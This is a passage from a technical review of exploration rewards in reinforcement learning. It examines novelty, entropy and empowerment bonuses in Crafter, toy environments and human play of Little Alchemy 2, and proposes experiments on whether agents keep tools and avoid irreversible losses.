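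Someone has to know what each item does before applying the rule. A new agent doesn't know this, and the purpose of exploring is to find out. If the designer applies the rule instead, the designer's knowledge of what is useful goes into the reward. Mohamed and colleagues present this kind of choice as an advantage of their method, since researchers who want a robot arm to handle a cube can restrict the relevant states to the cube's positions. Kanitscheider and colleagues went further in Minecraft and used a bonus that counted only listed items. Both are sensible ways to get a particular behaviour, but they make that behaviour weaker evidence about exploration in general.

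### Hiding the inventory from the bonus

The most direct test would be to train a reward-free agent whose bonus ignores the inventory, but no such experiment is known in Crafter or Minecraft. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) comes closest with No-inventory Crafter, which blacks out the inventory at the bottom of the image. It does this to test memory, and its agents receive the usual reward for each new achievement, so they have a reason to collect wood whether or not they can see the inventory. In the version used for comparison, agents also receive a list of 8,268 numbers instead of an image, so the inventory isn't the only difference between the two versions.

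To test this, researchers should hide the inventory only from the calculation of the bonus and let the agent see it when choosing actions. With RND, this means giving the target and predictor networks the map without the inventory strip below it. Hiding the inventory from the whole agent would be the wrong test, because the agent might fail to build a table after losing track of its wood.

Crafter suits this experiment because it places tables and furnaces on the map but keeps tools in the inventory. If the inventory strip were hidden from the bonus, wood would earn nothing until the agent used it to place a table, a pickaxe nothing until the agent dug into rock with it, and a sword nothing unless it changed the outcome of a fight. The random agent made each of these tools in about 7% of the episodes in which it had placed a table, compared with about 15% for RND. If RND's share fell to about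 7% for both tools, that would suggest it had been making them because they appeared in the inventory. If it kept making pickaxes but made fewer swords, that would be good evidence that it made pickaxes because they let it dig into rock. The runs would have to be much longer than a million steps for the agents to mine enough stone to learn what a pickaxe does.

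## Whether agents keep options open or only pass through new states

An agent may make a pickaxe because pickaxes let it dig into rock, and still have no reason to keep one. If exploration moved agents towards having more options, they would hold on to tools, save materials for later and avoid moves that cut them off from part of the world. An agent that only passes through new states would make a pickaxe, dig up a few stones and turn to something else, and losing the pickaxe would hardly affect what it did next. Both kinds of agent could unlock the same achievements, so a list of items collected doesn't distinguish them.

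### Bonuses that fade

With a count-based bonus of 1/√n, an agent receives a total reward of about 5.0 for its first ten pickaxes and about 1.0 for the 91st through 100th. As training continues, it loses most of its incentive to make pickaxes unless they lead to something still unfamiliar. Hafner's remark about agents getting bored fits this pattern.

Keeping an item can reduce its bonus faster than making it does. If each state includes the inventory, every step spent carrying a pickaxe counts as a visit to a state with a pickaxe. An agent that stood still with its first pickaxe for 100 steps would reduce the bonus for that state to 0.1 without making another.

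Mohamed and colleagues point out that the bonuses from RND and prediction-error curiosity fade, but the reward in C-TeC does not. A reward that never fades could give an agent a lasting reason to keep resources and tools, but only if the agent earns that reward by keeping them.

### When coverage pays for giving something up

State entropy doesn't fade either, but it rewards an agent for putting its tools down. In the door example, if the state description includes whether the agent holds the tool, the agent lacks it in four of the 14 states. An agent that always carries the tool can't raise its entropy above ln 10 ≈ 2.30. To reach the maximum of ln 14 ≈ 2.64, it has to spend 29% of its time without the tool. Similarly, if the description counts pieces of wood from zero to nine, an agent that maximises entropy spends as much time with no wood as with nine pieces, so it has to keep using up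 what it collects.

Permanently losing options can also raise coverage. Suppose the agent has only the four original positions, and one of them has a trapdoor into a cell the agent can never leave. In an endless run, an agent that maximises entropy should stay out, because its long-run entropy in the cell is zero. In a run of 1,000 steps, its best plan is to spend 200 steps in each of the four positions and the last 200 in the cell, which raises entropy from ln 4 ≈ 1.39 to ln 5 ≈ 1.61.

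A count-based bonus can send the agent through the trapdoor much earlier. Say it has visited each of the four positions 400 times, so that another visit pays 0.05, and has never seen the cell. Without discounting, the total bonuses are:

| Steps remaining | Stay among the four positions | Enter the closed cell |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 44 | 62 |
| 10,000 | 271 | 199 |

Entering the cell yields more reward if fewer than about 2,700 steps remain. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gives little weight to anything beyond the next few hundred steps, so it should enter however long the run is.

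When an agent has a fixed reward for each position, the cell is the best final position in only 20% of the ways the POWER theorems shuffle those rewards among positions. Most fixed goals therefore give a patient agent a reason to avoid the trapdoor, but an exploration reward may not.

### Two toy problems for C-TeC

Mohamed and colleagues use a small tree to show how C-TeC differs from ETD, which rewards distance from the states already visited in the episode. At each node the agent can move to the left child, move to the right child or stay, but it can't go back up. Moves from the root nearly always work, except that the agent has a 10% chance of taking a random action at any node. One level down, a move to a child works only 10% of the time. An episode lasts at most ten steps, so an agent that reaches this level after one step and spends the other nine trying to descend has about a 61%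 chance of succeeding, ignoring the random actions.

After 20,000 episodes, the ETD agent spent most of its time at the deepest node, while the C-TeC agent tended to stay at a node one level below the root, where the tree branches. ETD's bonus is large at the deepest node because that node takes a long time to reach from anywhere above it. The bonus also doesn't shrink from one episode to the next, since ETD compares the agent's state only with others from the same episode. Mohamed and colleagues see this as a drawback because the agent may waste training time returning to distant states it has already visited.

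C-TeC's idealised reward is the entropy of the agent's future plus a term for how familiar that future is. Suppose half of the stored experience is at a branching node and a quarter is at each of the two nodes below it. Only one future is possible from a bottom node, so the reward there is 0 + ln 0.25 ≈ −1.39. If the futures from the branching node have the same proportions as the stored experience, the two terms cancel to zero, the highest possible reward. The agent therefore gets a higher reward by keeping its options open at the branching node, where it can still reach either bottom node.

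But C-TeC calculates these futures from the agent's past behavior. If the agent had always stayed at the branching node, its stored experience would contain only one future from there, even if the tree allowed many. An option therefore counts only if the agent sometimes uses it. A pickaxe that the agent carried but never used would add variety to its futures only by appearing in the inventory.

In a second toy problem, the agent picks one of two branches at the start of a 30-step episode and has no influence on what happens afterwards. In the left branch, it moves down one level per step, so it soon reaches the last node and stays there. In the right branch, it has a 90% chance of staying where it is at each step. C-TeC chooses the left branch, which is a dead end, and ETD chooses the right.

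Mohamed and colleagues explain that C-TeC favours futures that match its stored experience, in which the most common state is the last node on the left. If that node made up 90% of the stored experience, an agent there would earn ln 0.9 ≈ −0.11, close to the maximum, even though its future is completely fixed. A reward based on future states therefore keeps an agent at a branching point in one environment but leads it to a dead end in another.

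### How far ahead C-TeC looks

Mohamed and colleagues suggest that C-TeC beat ETD in Crafter because it looked ahead. The tree gives this some support, but the agent in the tree looked much further ahead than the one they trained in Craftax-Classic.

The software chooses a future state by drawing a random number of steps, and a higher contrastive discount makes that number larger on average. In the tree, the discount was 0.9, which gives an average of ten steps, counting the next state as step one. In Craftax-Classic it was 0.3, which gives an average of 1.4 steps and picks the next state 70% of the time. In a theoretical appendix, Mohamed and colleagues simplify the Craftax setting so that the future state is always the next state.

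The discount changes how varied the sampled futures are from the branching node. Suppose the agent keeps trying to descend and chooses left and right equally often, leaving aside random actions and the end of the episode. With a discount of 0.9, about 53% of the sampled futures lie below the node, and the entropy of all sampled futures is about 1.06. With a discount of 0.3, only 14% lie below it, and the entropy is about 0.49.

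Mohamed and colleagues ran the Crafter comparison separately, using ETD's code, and don't report the contrastive discount they used there. Looking ahead could explain C-TeC's lead if the discount was 0.99, but is unlikely to if it was 0.3.

Their results with simulated robots offer only mixed support. C-TeC and ETD performed about equally in a maze with a four-legged robot, and C-TeC did better, though less consistently, in a maze with a humanoid. ETD did better in the only object-handling task, in which a robot arm moves a cube between bins. With C-TeC, the arm explored best at a discount factor of 0.99 and the humanoid at smaller values.

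ETD may also have done worse in Crafter because it used its published settings. *Episodic Novelty Through Temporal Distance* (2025) tuned those settings by grid search for environments with sparse rewards, where the bonus is added to the task reward, and they may not suit training on the bonus alone.

### Entropy and empowerment over time

In Crafter, entropy rose early and then levelled off for both people and agents, while empowerment grew steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that entropy could guide exploration while many states are still new, and that empowerment gives more guidance once a player has seen most of them. The two curves may differ largely because of how the researchers calculated them, so they may not show the shift towards keeping options open that the general view predicts.

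Lidayan and colleagues calculate each state's empowerment from the transitions the player has experienced, then sum it over all states. Entropy depends on how the player divides its time among states. If a player keeps finding new states, spends equal time in each, and has two distinguishable outcomes available in every one, each new state adds ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to the total empowerment.

| States found so far | Entropy | Summed empowerment |
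|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.61 | 69 |
| 200 | 5.30 | 139 |
| 400 | 5.99 | 277 |
| 800 | 6.68 | 555 |

Each doubling of the number of states found adds 0.69 to entropy but doubles the summed empowerment. If the player finds states at a constant rate, entropy rises more and more slowly while empowerment rises in a straight line, even though the player's behaviour hasn't changed.

Losses also hardly affect the sum. A player who dies loses every tool, but the states in which it used them remain in the total. The sum is therefore closer to a record of what the player has learned to do than to a count of its current options. It also covers only one step ahead, because most meaningful changes in Crafter take one step. A pickaxe therefore adds to the sum when the player faces rock, but not when the player carries it across a field. To test whether players keep their options open, researchers could calculate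 empowerment for the player's current state at each moment, looking perhaps 50 steps ahead.

NovelD, which seeks novelty, ended with higher summed empowerment than the children did, so an agent can build up this kind of control without being rewarded for it. Lidayan and colleagues did not train any agent on empowerment itself because calculating it at that scale would take too much computing power.

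In the preprint, Lidayan and colleagues found that people's exploration scores rose with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. In the peer-reviewed version, adults' scores rose with all three, so the preprint's contrast between empowerment and information gain no longer holds for adults. The peer-reviewed version also reports that the random agents did worst on almost all the exploration scores, which is better evidence than the preprint gave that intrinsic rewards help agents in Crafter.

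### Agents rewarded for control

A reward for control might make agents keep their options open if novelty alone doesn't. Mantiuk and colleagues used a grid world of lava and ice in which the agent starts in a corner and can leave only through a gateway, a gap between walls and lava. The agent can reach the larger area beyond the gateway by a slippery shortcut across ice or by a longer, more reliable route.

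The definition of the empowerment reward helps explain why the agent trained on it never left its starting state in the simpler of two simulations. A state consists of the agent's position and the direction it faces, and the agent can step forward, turn left or turn right. On ordinary floor these actions lead to three different states, even next to a wall, where stepping forward leaves the agent in place. One-step empowerment is therefore ln 3 ≈ 1.10, and the larger area gives no more reward per step than the corner. It gives less at first, because the agent treats the results of untried actions as unpredictable, which lowers a state's empowerment until the agent has tried the actions there.

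The second simulation used DreamerV3, which learned its own state description from images over a million steps. The agent with the empowerment reward explored the whole starting corner but still didn't get through the gap, while agents with the other rewards did. In separate grids where nothing moved at random, the empowerment agent settled near its starting point or far from walls and lava. Mantiuk and colleagues interpret staying away from walls as a way to keep several future paths open. Where obstacles moved unpredictably, the agent kept moving to maintain its influence.

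The agent stayed away from walls, which is fairly direct evidence that it kept its options open, but it was rewarded for control, so this isn't evidence about exploration rewards. It also kept only nearby cells within reach. It gave up the rest of the map because getting there meant passing through places where it temporarily had less control.

The DreamerV3 agent trained on the novelty reward had the least varied observations and actions of all the agents, because small changes in its learned state description made familiar places count as new. It could collect reward by moving back and forth among a few of these places, without opening up new areas or preserving access to them.

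### People playing Little Alchemy

People seem to prefer items they can use to make more items, at least when they can guess what those will be. In *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game*, Brändle, Stocks and colleagues (2023) analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2, a game that some people play for hours although it gives no external reward. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements two at a time to create up to 720 others. Only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible combinations work.

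The researchers compared two explanations of what players try next. The first is a preference for elements they have seldom used:

U = √( ln T / (t + 1) )

where t is the number of times the player has used the element and T is the number of moves so far. Like 1/√n, this falls to a tenth of its value after 99 uses if T stays the same. The other is a preference for combinations whose result can lead to many further elements. Brändle and colleagues call this empowerment, although it counts possible products and isn't the mutual information that Lidayan and colleagues calculate. By this count, "human" leads to 83 other elements and "alien" to one.

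Players don't know the recipes, so the researchers estimated what people might expect using neural networks trained on word meanings and part of the recipe list. They then compared each choice with a random available alternative. The coefficient was 0.38 for empowerment and 0.22 for the preference for seldom-used elements. Some of the empowerment effect comes from players choosing combinations that were likely to work. When the comparison used the true recipes and matched each choice with an alternative that had the same outcome, success or failure, the empowerment coefficient was only 0.08, though still clearly above zero.

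Brändle and colleagues also simulated players of the game for 200 moves each. A player that favoured rarely used elements discovered only slightly more than a random one, while a player that chose by empowerment and knew all the recipes discovered more than people did. In Crafter, too, agents that sought novelty got only a little further up the technology tree than random ones.

The researchers tested the role of knowledge with two smaller versions of the game. Both used the same recipes, but one replaced the names with meaningless words and scrambled the pictures. The 97 players of the meaningful version discovered 89 elements on average, and empowerment had a coefficient of 0.30. The 98 players of the meaningless version discovered 28 on average, with no sign that empowerment guided them. Both groups were paid for new elements, so neither explored without external reward. Still, the result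 suggests that people seek options only when they have some idea of what things are for. An RND agent starts Crafter with about as much knowledge as a player of the meaningless version.

Elements stay in the game's inventory permanently, and combining them uses nothing up. Because a player can't lose options, the game tests only whether the player gains new ones, not whether it preserves those it has.

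### Whether anyone has measured keeping

In Crafter, acquiring a tool is nearly the same as keeping it. None of the game's 17 actions drops a tool, so a player keeps a pickaxe until it dies, whatever its reward. Players do use up materials when they make tools and build, but the achievement measures used by Hafner, Lidayan and colleagues, and Mohamed and colleagues don't show whether an agent saves materials. None of the three studies reports hoarding, or how long an agent kept materials it could have used.

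The closest evidence about saving resources comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where Burda and colleagues found that agents trained with both RND and the game score rarely saved their keys for later doors. The closest evidence about avoiding irreversible losses comes from Mantiuk and colleagues, who counted deaths alongside the number of states discovered. However, their agents started again after dying, so no loss was permanent for the learning algorithm.

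Researchers could measure saving in Crafter by recording what the agent holds at each step and what it could have made. An agent that saves would stand next to a table with enough wood for a sword and keep the wood. A random agent would often keep it too, because it seldom chooses the action that makes the sword, so researchers would have to compare the two agents from the same starting place with the same materials.

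A one-way passage on the Crafter map would test how agents treat permanent losses. Researchers could vary how many materials and unexplored areas the agent leaves behind, while keeping the familiar surroundings the same. An agent that keeps its options open should become more reluctant to go through as the loss grows, even if it has no immediate use for what it would lose. An agent that seeks only novelty should go through as soon as it expects more novelty on the far side.
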